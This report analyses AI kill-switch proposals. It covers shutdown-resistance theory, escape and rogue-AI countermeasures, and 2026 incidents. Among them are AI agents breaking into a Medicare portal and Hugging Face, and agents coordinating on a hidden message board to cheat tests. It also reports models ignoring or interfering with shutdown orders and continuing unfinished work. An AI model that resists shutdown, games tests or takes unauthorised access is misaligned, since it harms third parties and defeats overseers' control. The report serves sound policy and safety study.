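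### Questions to ask about a kill-switch proposal

1. What would stop: an agent, a customer's access, a model, or the development of new models? What would keep running?
2. Where would the stop act, and which copies would it miss?
3. Who would decide to use it, and who would carry out the decision?
4. Would anyone have a legal duty to keep it working, and would outsiders test it?
5. Would it take effect after a worrying test result, after the first misbehaviour, or only after somebody had suffered harm?
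6. How long would it take, including the time needed to notice the problem and make the decision?
7. Who could restart the system, and what would they have to show first?

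## Whether an AI system would let itself be switched off

An AI agent that can run commands and send messages might be able to disable its own stop button or talk people out of pressing it. One objection to kill switches is therefore that they work only if the system does not resist being shut down.

Whether operators alone determine if an AI system stops depends on what the system can reach. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, with an imagined robot that knows people could shut it down and can disable its own off switch. MuZero almost certainly knows nothing about being shut down and can't prevent it, so whether it stops depends only on its operators. Whether the robot stops also depends on its goal, in the sense that it acts as though it had one.

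A switch outside the model, such as Control Room's permission check, does not require the model's consent. But an agent could get around it by breaking into the servers that run the check or persuading an engineer not to order a stop. Engineers can therefore try either to keep the switch out of the system's reach or to build a system that has no reason to interfere with it. Most of the theory is about the second approach.

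### Why almost any goal could lead to resistance

The AI researcher Stuart Russell says, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee could resist shutdown without fearing death, because it will fail if somebody turns it off. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. A capable system might disable the shutdown code, physically block the off button, manipulate its programmers or build new agents that have no button.

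Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds two gaps in this argument. First, a system may have several goals, perhaps including respect for people's wishes, so staying on could help with the coffee and still be the worse choice overall. Second, people use the argument to show that AI could cause a catastrophe, but a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals a system might have. The argument therefore needs further assumptions in the cases that matter most.

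The argument also has mathematical versions. One, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that training determines a system's values only for situations that came up in training, and that in a new situation all the values that fit its training are equally likely. Shutting down is one option among many, and most of the possible values favour something else. Thorstad replies that models carry lessons over to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

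*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to a proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It argues that knowing how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about how a particular agent will behave. Resistance to shutdown is a plausible fault, especially in a system built around a single goal, but none of these arguments shows that every capable system will have it.

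### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *The Off-Switch Game* that uncertainty about what people want would give a system a reason not to disable its off switch.

Suppose a robot is considering whether to pull down its owner's old garden shed. It wants whatever is best for her, but doesn't know whether she would like the shed gone. It has three choices:

1. **Act.** The robot pulls down the shed without giving her a chance to stop it.
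2. **Switch itself off.** Nothing happens, which is worth 0.
3. **Defer.** The robot tells her its plan and waits. She either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot estimates that removing the shed is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers and she always judges correctly, she allows the removal only when it benefits her, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, even though it estimates that she would probably approve.

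Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always makes the right choice, deferring to the human is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. Deferring is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

People make mistakes, though. If the owner gives the wrong answer at rate *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring to her is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. That is more than 2, the value of ignoring her, only if *e* is below 0.4. If she is wrong more often than that, the robot serves her better by not deferring.

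The limit gets much stricter as the robot becomes more confident.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is better while the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure will therefore defer only to somebody who is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. The fixed error rate is a simplification, because people in the paper's model make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This makes deferring more attractive for important decisions.

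Sometimes a system should ignore its switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child a big red off switch. A designer could make a system more willing to defer by making it less certain about its choices, but a very uncertain system can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In their simulations, uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

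### What the game leaves out

In the game, the robot loses nothing by asking. If waiting for the owner's answer reduced the payoff by 5, deferring to a perfect judge would be worth only 1, and the robot would act without asking. The game also covers only one decision, and the human's answer is the robot's only new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, investigate for itself and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes, because the patterns in the original paper are typically unrealistic.

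Carey (2017) raises a more damaging objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a system learns what people want from their behaviour. Carey asks what happens if the programmers make a mistake in setting it up.

In his example, there is a 10 per cent chance that a plus sign has replaced a minus sign in the system's description of human values. This error makes a harmful action look beneficial whichever of the possible human preferences is the true one, so an order to stop can't change the system's decision, even though it is still uncertain about those preferences. In 5 per cent of cases, the system ignores the order and causes a loss of 50. Those cases contribute −2.5 to the average result, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human can't expect to come out ahead.

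Carey then adds a rule that makes the system obey a stop command regardless of its calculations. The human can now get an average result of +0.9, but the average becomes negative again if the faulty system can avoid the situation where the rule applies.

He concludes that safety should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on a complete and correct description of human values. This is a strong argument for an external switch. Uncertainty makes a system correctable only for mistakes its designers allowed for, but an emergency stop also has to work for mistakes they missed.

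### When the system knows more than the person

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption.

Their example is an assistant helping a user delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. Neither knows what the other knows, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

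| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running unknown code would be worth −1 on average. A user with version 2.0 should agree, because it would be worth +2. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the user, even though she is rational and their goals are identical.

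The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues show that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can safely leave every decision to her. But they also prove that partial remedies, such as giving the human more information or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages, can make the best assistant defer less often.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL system will shut down when a vigilant human would ask it to, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the system knows what the human has observed. Real agents may fall well short of these conditions. For example, a programming agent that has read thousands of files knows a lot that its supervisor doesn't, but may know little about why the supervisor wants it to stop.

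### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) assumes that an AI system has a "big red button" and examines how to keep the system from learning to avoid it. Newspapers wrongly described the paper as Google's kill switch for dangerous AI.

In one thought experiment, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. The robot learns from these interruptions that going outside earns fewer points on average, and it starts staying indoors, though nobody meant to teach it that. A robot that learned in the same way could also find that disabling its off button improved its score.

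Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour and to keep it from affecting what the robot learns about the task. The robot should learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Forced stops don't distort Q-learning's estimates in the long run, because it estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice next, whatever it actually does. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions affect what it learns, but a simple change corrects this.

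"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that even an idealised agent, more capable than any real computer could be, can be safely interruptible. The paper presents this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown, since it shows that great ability doesn't by itself lead to resistance. But the proof assumes that the designers have given the agent the correct goal, and an emergency stop is needed most when they haven't. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also require that the agent can always return to any situation, which is not true of an agent that can permanently delete files.

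### Why indifference is hard to build

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown, as a research problem. To study it in a simple form, they asked how to design a system with a shutdown button. The system should:

1. shut down when somebody presses the button;
2. not try to prevent the press;
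3. not try to cause it;
4. make sure that any new agents it builds also obey the button;
5. otherwise do its job well.

An AI system rewarded for shutting down may still resist shutdown, or may try to cause it, depending on the size of the reward. Suppose the system values finishing its job at 10. If the reward for shutdown is 2, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If the reward is 20, it gains by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the expected value of the job changes.

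"Utility indifference" keeps adjusting the reward so that the system expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. One of two faults Soares and colleagues found in it is that the system won't give up even the slightest value to preserve its ability to be shut down. If it writes software to control construction machinery, it won't take a moment to make the machines obey the button. Carey adds that the system might dismantle the button if the parts were useful for something else. An agent trained in Orseau and Armstrong's way would presumably neglect the button too, since it acts as if nobody will use it.

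The other, stranger fault is that the system can arrange its own shutdown to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It could also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button when the coin lands tails. The system values each plan by what it expects if the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so this plan seems to be worth 10. The system therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change how the coin lands.

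Soares and colleagues left the problem unsolved. Thornley's three theorems explain more generally why it is difficult. Agents that prefer the shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to cause or prevent a press accordingly, and agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later. Since useful work often requires patience, there is a trade-off between usefulness and safe shutdown.

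The theorems hold only under certain conditions, so researchers can look for a useful agent that does not meet one of those conditions. Building on Thornley's work, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, which leaves the agents no reason to prolong their own operation. Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. In a small game where an agent can extend its time to collect more coins, such an agent chooses at random between the short and long games, however many coins the long one offers.

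*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving a system the goal of being shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. A system without access to its own switch might manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

Thorstad also thinks Thornley's theorems leave out the effect of a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a system that cares about people's wishes may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. An urgent request is also evidence that carrying on would be dangerous. This reply is fair for a system whose goals are mostly right, but Carey's example shows that it can fail when the goals are wrong, because the faulty system learned nothing from the order.

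In experiments, some models have ignored, delayed or interfered with instructions to shut down. All seven models tested in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) did so, though most did so rarely. Researchers disagree about what this shows. Thorstad points out that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in one well-known case, which suggests confusion about conflicting orders. Biyani and colleagues found that some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, and gave unfinished work as the reason. Neither finding establishes that today's models have a lasting drive to survive, but resistance to shutdown is a problem for operators whatever causes it.

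### Which proposals depend on the system's cooperation

A pause agreement depends on it least, because a model that nobody has trained can't resist. The agreement needs the cooperation of governments instead.

No model can run on chips without power, whatever its goals. It also cannot escape a keep-alive licence by blocking messages, because the chips stop working if the licence is not renewed. Before a compute cutoff, however, a capable system could deceive the people who would order it, or try to steal the key used to sign licences.

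An in-lab shutdown is more exposed to tampering, since the switch is software in the same company as the agents it has to stop. The Hugging Face breach showed that isolation alone is not enough. A system could also avoid being stopped by hiding its behaviour from the monitors that would trigger a shutdown. Developers can reduce both risks by keeping the permission check small, running it on machines that agents can't reach, and using records that agents can't edit.

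Shutdown duties and halt orders come last because they work only as well as the mechanism the company has built. The law depends very little on the model's cooperation if that mechanism cuts off inference from outside the model, but almost entirely if it only sends agents an instruction to stop. H.R. 9917 counts sabotage of a shutdown as a covered incident, which lets the government respond to resistance but doesn't prevent it. The rule the bill requires could do more by specifying that the mechanism must work even when the model ignores every instruction.

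## Whether a shutdown can reach every copy

A shutdown mechanism stops only the copies of a model that it is connected to, even if it works when the model ignores every instruction. The same weights may be running in other buildings, under other owners, or on machines that nobody has recorded.

Michael Vermeer of RAND thinks a worldwide cutoff is almost impossible, but he told Hall that a local one is "probably technically trivial". Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, also doubts a worldwide cutoff. He told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the whole internet. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that AI runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and that somebody would have to find all of it first.

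Both views can be right because they concern different targets. OpenAI can stop a research job on its own servers in 35 seconds, but nobody can do the same to every AI system in the world. Most incidents fall between these extremes, and the difficulty of a shutdown depends on how many copies of the model exist and who holds them.

### Five places a model can run

An international pause agreement limits the training of new models, so it does not stop copies that are already running. It can only prevent a more capable model from being built and then spreading. Whether the other three proposals can reach a copy depends on where that copy is.

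| Where the copy runs | In-lab shutdown | Shutdown duty and halt order | Compute cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Yes | Yes, through the developer | Yes |
| A partner's cloud | Only with the partner's cooperation, or if its servers check with the developer | Yes, if the law covers the partner | Yes, through the cloud company |
| A customer's own site | Not unless the customer has accepted a remote control | Only if the law covers the customer | Yes, if someone can order the site disconnected |
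| Anywhere, from downloaded open weights | No | Only by ordering each operator to stop | At known sites, or on chips that need a keep-alive licence |
| Anywhere, from stolen weights | No | Hardly, since a thief is unlikely to obey | At known sites, or on chips that need a keep-alive licence |

Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, can run in most of these places. Mistral serves it through its own API, and Microsoft was the first cloud company to offer it, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. Anyone selling access to the model needs a commercial licence from Mistral, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains. The licence requirement gives Mistral some influence over commercial hosts, but a host's own staff would still have to stop its servers.

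Customers can also run the model on their own premises or in a private cloud. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral presents this as an advantage because organisations can apply their own security policies instead of their provider's. Those organisations also become responsible for stopping the model, and many may be unprepared. ITPro's article on kill switches cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

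Customers can prepare by giving agents passwords that expire. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that he recommends this so that "agents don't operate in perpetuity". Once its password expires, an agent can't use the system that the password opened, even if nobody has noticed anything wrong, but the model behind the agent keeps running.

Downloaded copies are much harder to reach. Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026, and anyone can now download them from Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral could withdraw the model from its own API and ask Hugging Face to remove the file, but neither step would shut down copies people have already downloaded. SB 1047's shutdown duty exempted such copies.

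The developer's other protections also weaken after a download. Mistral warns that the safeguards on its API don't automatically carry over to copies that people host themselves, according to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). The model itself is trained to refuse harmful requests, and Mistral says it refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks. But the licence allows further training, which someone with the weights could use to make the model refuse less.

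A government could order known operators to stop using a downloaded model. A hospital or bank would probably obey, but a criminal group would not. A regulator could stop a hidden copy without finding it, but only if the copy ran on a chip that required a keep-alive licence. The regulator would then have to stop renewing licences for every chip that might be running the model, including those doing harmless work.

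Stolen weights present the same problem, and the thief also has reason to hide them from the start. If a foreign intelligence service took the weights, its government might also protect the buildings where the copies ran. An in-lab shutdown can help only before the theft is complete, for example by stopping an agent that is sending the weights to an outside server.

### One server against a training cluster

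According to Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026), Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up about 1,050 gigabytes (GB). A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory, has 1,128 GB, so the whole model just fits on one server, with about 78 GB left for the text it is working on and other temporary data.

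In practice the fit is very tight. *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from Unsloth, which makes compressed versions of models, lists the one-byte version at 1.1 terabytes (1,100 GB) and recommends about 1.2 terabytes of memory. An operator with many users or long documents would want chips with more memory, or a second server.

Compression makes the model easier to run. Mistral's own compressed version needs four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips, according to Stanciuc. Hugging Face has run the model on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens a second, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). That is about 1.3 million tokens a day, which is slow for a business with many customers but enough for one agent to do a good deal of work. Unsloth's smallest version takes about 233 GB but loses some accuracy.

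Training the model took far more hardware. Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia chips, enough to fill 475 eight-chip servers, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). The largest developers train on tens of thousands of chips. At 700 watts a chip, a cluster of 20,000 uses 14 megawatts before cooling, while eight chips use 5.6 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles. A single eight-chip server would be too small to require registration even under MIRI's draft treaty, and satellites could not identify it.

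Suppose the authorities disconnect 99 per cent of the chips in each of two cases. In the first, a developer training a model on a cluster of 20,000 chips is left with 200. Even if the run could continue on so few, a three-month job would take 25 years. In the second, 1,000 organisations each run one copy of a finished model on their own server. Ten copies survive, all working at full speed, and their owners can make more.

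A compute cutoff is much more likely to stop training than to stop existing copies of a model. A training run needs most of its chips at once, usually in places that are hard to hide, while each copy of a finished model can run independently of the others.

The size of today's most capable models still limits where someone can hide a copy. Spider's Web notes that a gaming computer typically has 16 to 32 GB of main memory, far too little to run Large 4 in any useful form. The phones and laptops that Wilson mentions run much smaller models. A search for copies of a trillion-parameter model could therefore focus on data centres, company servers and a few expensive workstations. This limit will loosen as ordinary computers gain memory and developers fit more ability into smaller models.

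The size of a model's weights also slows theft a little. Sending 1,050 GB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about two hours and twenty minutes. A developer could stretch this to days by limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights, which would give it more time to detect the theft.

### How long a halt would hold

If a government halts a closed model because of something the model can do, the halt is useful only until an open-weight model can do the same thing, since people can then get the ability elsewhere. How long that takes depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

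The gap is hard to state as a single number. Scher and colleagues allow six months for a Chinese company to catch up with a paused United States, but this is only a rough guide because it concerns companies, not open weights. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, though, and News.at reports that several of them rank above Mistral Large 4 on a general index of ability.

An open-weight model might be a year behind closed models in one skill and level with them in another. In blind comparisons published by Mistral, people preferred the programming answers of Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 to those of Mistral's open-weight Large 4 on 78 per cent of prompts. On one test of locating objects in images, however, Large 4 scored 42 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 41 per cent, according to IO+.

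A model's willingness to do a task also matters. ITPro reports Mistral's claim that Large 4 solved 93 per cent of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while the closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI solved almost none because they declined some of the steps. These results are weak evidence of which model is better at hacking. But someone whose requests the closed models refuse already gets more use from a weaker model that complies, and would lose nothing if the closed models were halted.

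If open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, a halt order issued two months after a closed model's release would keep its abilities scarce for about four months. That could be long enough for software companies to repair the flaws the model had found, or for hospitals and banks to strengthen their defences. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted 19 days, well within such a period. A halt meant to last for years would also need to cover developers of open-weight models in every country able to train them, as a pause agreement tries to do.

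The gap matters much less when the danger comes from one system's behaviour, since stopping that system ends the harm it is doing.

### RAND's last resorts

The hardest case is an AI system that has escaped human control and copied itself around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer assumes that such a system is an imminent and catastrophic threat, and looks for measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice. His doubts about these global options don't apply to local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, which he leaves out.

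The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer thinks a worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of explosions, and the result is very uncertain because buildings shield the equipment inside them. Large computing centres, which would be the main targets, may be especially well shielded.

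The pulses could wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that if the targets are known, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would do less harm.

Governments could also try to shut down the internet to stop the AI from spreading further or coordinating its copies. They could try to disrupt the systems that direct traffic between networks and look up website addresses, or physically disconnect major exchange points and undersea cables. But the internet has no central switch, and it has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect all of it quickly enough to be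 useful.

A partial internet shutdown would still disrupt payments, emergency services and industrial control systems. A capable AI might find other routes for its messages, and copies already on servers would keep running. People would then have to find and remove those copies without the internet to coordinate the work.

The last option is to use other AI tools against the rogue AI. What Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies and delete them. These tools would do less damage to infrastructure, and Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work, but nobody has shown that they would. A tool with enough independence to defeat the rogue AI might be hard to control. The tool's main advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI might be limited to computers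 it could break into.

Vermeer suggests that several measures together might work better than any one alone, though even a combination could fail. He concludes that existing tools probably can't stop an AI that has already spread worldwide, so preventing such a crisis is essential, and that governments should plan with their partners before one occurs.

The study is preliminary, and much of its pessimism comes from assuming an extremely capable AI that can survive without people to maintain its hardware. A model that still depended on large servers and human technicians could run in fewer places. Vermeer's advice to plan ahead is more promising against such a model, because governments and companies could prepare to make many local cutoffs at once. Each cutoff might only require unplugging a cable, but someone would have to know which cable, and the owner would have to agree to unplug it.

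## Who would order a stop, how soon and at what cost

The delay in stopping an AI system includes the time it takes to notice a problem, decide that it justifies a stop, and carry out the stop. Control Room's 35 seconds cover only the last step. In most of the incidents that came to light in 2026, noticing took longest, often by weeks.

### Weeks to notice, a day to stop

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research task about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. After the model had trouble finding the figures, its agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the portal holds only aggregate statistics and that OpenAI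 found no evidence of access to patients' records.

The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, using an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

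OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. According to Anews, OpenAI's later public account lists credentials among the things the model accessed. An official deciding in mid-September whether to order a halt would have been misinformed about an agent that had finished its work three months earlier. In *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have responded better.

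Anthropic's delay was at least as long. Its models broke into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and the earliest cases date from April, according to PBS. The company started looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs.

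| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Victim informed | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian prime minister |
| Anthropic's three test incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |

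Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to notice its earliest incident, then stopped the tests in less than a day. Detection was slow partly because Anthropic had run the tests without the monitoring it uses for released models, so nobody saw the evidence until they had a reason to read the transcripts.

Better monitoring shortens the time it takes to detect a problem but can reveal a delay in stopping the run afterward. In OpenAI's September incident, an alert came within minutes of a model reaching an outside chatbot, but the run continued for hours.

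Outsiders may learn of an incident even later. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. A government can't order a halt during that interval unless it has its own source of information.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a monitor raises an alarm about a widely used model. Stopping the model for a day would cost $50 million in lost sales and idle chips. If the alarm is true, the model is about to cause a $1 billion loss, and stopping it has an 80 per cent chance of preventing that loss.

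If *p* is the probability that the alarm is true, a stop averts an average loss of *p* × 0.8 × $1 billion, or $800 million × *p*. That exceeds the $50 million cost when *p* is above 50 ÷ 800, or 6.25 per cent, so stopping saves money on average if more than one alarm in sixteen is true.

Now suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the loss, because the rest would fall on people it would never have to compensate. A stop would save the company $80 million × *p* on average but would still cost it $50 million, so it would gain from stopping only if *p* were above 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5 per cent.

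An alarm with a 20 per cent chance of being true falls between the two thresholds. Stopping the model would cost $50 million and avert an average loss of $160 million, so it would be worthwhile overall. But the company would save only $16 million of its own money, so stopping would leave it $34 million worse off.

Michael Vermeer of RAND described this difficulty to Hall when he said that the incentives are "just not aligned" to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial. In practice, a company may bear more than a tenth of the loss if customers leave after a disaster or courts make it pay damages. Its staff may also care about people outside the company. But the less a company expects to pay for the harm, the more certain it will want to be before it stops.

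Waiting for certainty can also make a stop less effective. Mark Nitzberg told Hall that people might have to decide before they had all the information. Suppose an investigation would settle whether the alarm was true, but the delay would cut the chance of averting the loss from 80 to 40 per cent. Counting everyone's losses, stopping at once is better than investigating first whenever *p* is above about 11 per cent. If the company investigated first and found that the alarm was true, a stop would save it only $40 million on average, less than the $50 million cost, so it would have no financial reason to stop.

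Other changes to the example move the threshold in different directions.

| Who decides, and what they count | Cost of the stop | Average loss averted if the alarm is true | Stop if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody who counts everyone's losses | $50 million | $800 million | 6.25% |
| A company that bears a tenth of the loss | $50 million | $80 million | 62.5% |
| The same company, if defying a stop order brings a $20 million fine | $30 million more than defying it | $80 million | 37.5% |
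| Somebody who also counts $200 million of disruption to customers | $250 million | $800 million | 31.25% |
| The company, if stopping one job for $500,000 is enough | $500,000 | $80 million | 0.625% |

The $20 million fine in this example is the most that H.R. 9917 would allow for one day of defiance. It narrows the gap between the company's interest and everyone else's but doesn't close it, although a court order and bad publicity would add to the pressure.

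The last row is the best argument for precise shutdown mechanisms. Even a company that cares only about its own money has a reason to act on weak evidence if it can end one job cheaply, but it has a reason to wait if it can only switch off its main product.

### The case against giving the government the switch

An official who could order a stop would have different incentives. The official's department wouldn't pay the $50 million, but the public would blame the official for a disaster that an order might have prevented, so the official might stop a model on almost any alarm. If one alarm in fifty were true, acting on all fifty would cost $2.5 billion and avert an average loss of $800 million.

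Officials would also make mistakes, because they would depend on the company or its victims for information. Someone who wanted to harm a company or its customers might fabricate evidence of an incident to provoke an order. H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act after determining that an incident had occurred, but it sets no standard of proof for that decision.

A government might use the power for its own ends, for example to punish a company that had criticised it or, before an election, to cut off a service that its opponents relied on. H.R. 9917 has some protections against this, such as reports to Congress and court review. But an order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it, and a week's outage could be enough to disrupt an election campaign.

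The text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of "a violation of law or the terms of service". Terms of service can prohibit a great deal that is legal. The clause doesn't expressly require a company to suspend an account whenever the Secretary identifies one, but it would give an official a ready-made way to press for the removal of a particular user, such as a journalist or a campaign group.

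A stop also harms people who depend on the model. In the table's fourth row, $200 million of disruption raises the threshold from 6.25 to 31.25 per cent. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers lost access for 19 days. The harm to a hospital or power company from a sudden stop could far exceed what it pays the developer.

H.R. 9917 would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rule on shutdown capabilities, but not when issuing an emergency order. An emergency order would have to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which covers the danger from the model and leaves out the harm from stopping it. Extending the infrastructure requirement to emergency orders would be a simple improvement.

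These objections are stronger against a broad power to switch off whole models than against a power to make a company stop one job or account that it has refused to stop. They don't solve the problem with leaving every decision to the company, whose threshold in the example is ten times too high.

### The July breach

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case for testing the four proposals. OpenAI described its alerts and decisions in *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

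OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from the internal research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent.

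OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it was not allowed to have. On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the same kind of cybersecurity test and recognised that the agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

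On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, repaired it and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

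The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI had not yet recognised its own part in it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Unnamed sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

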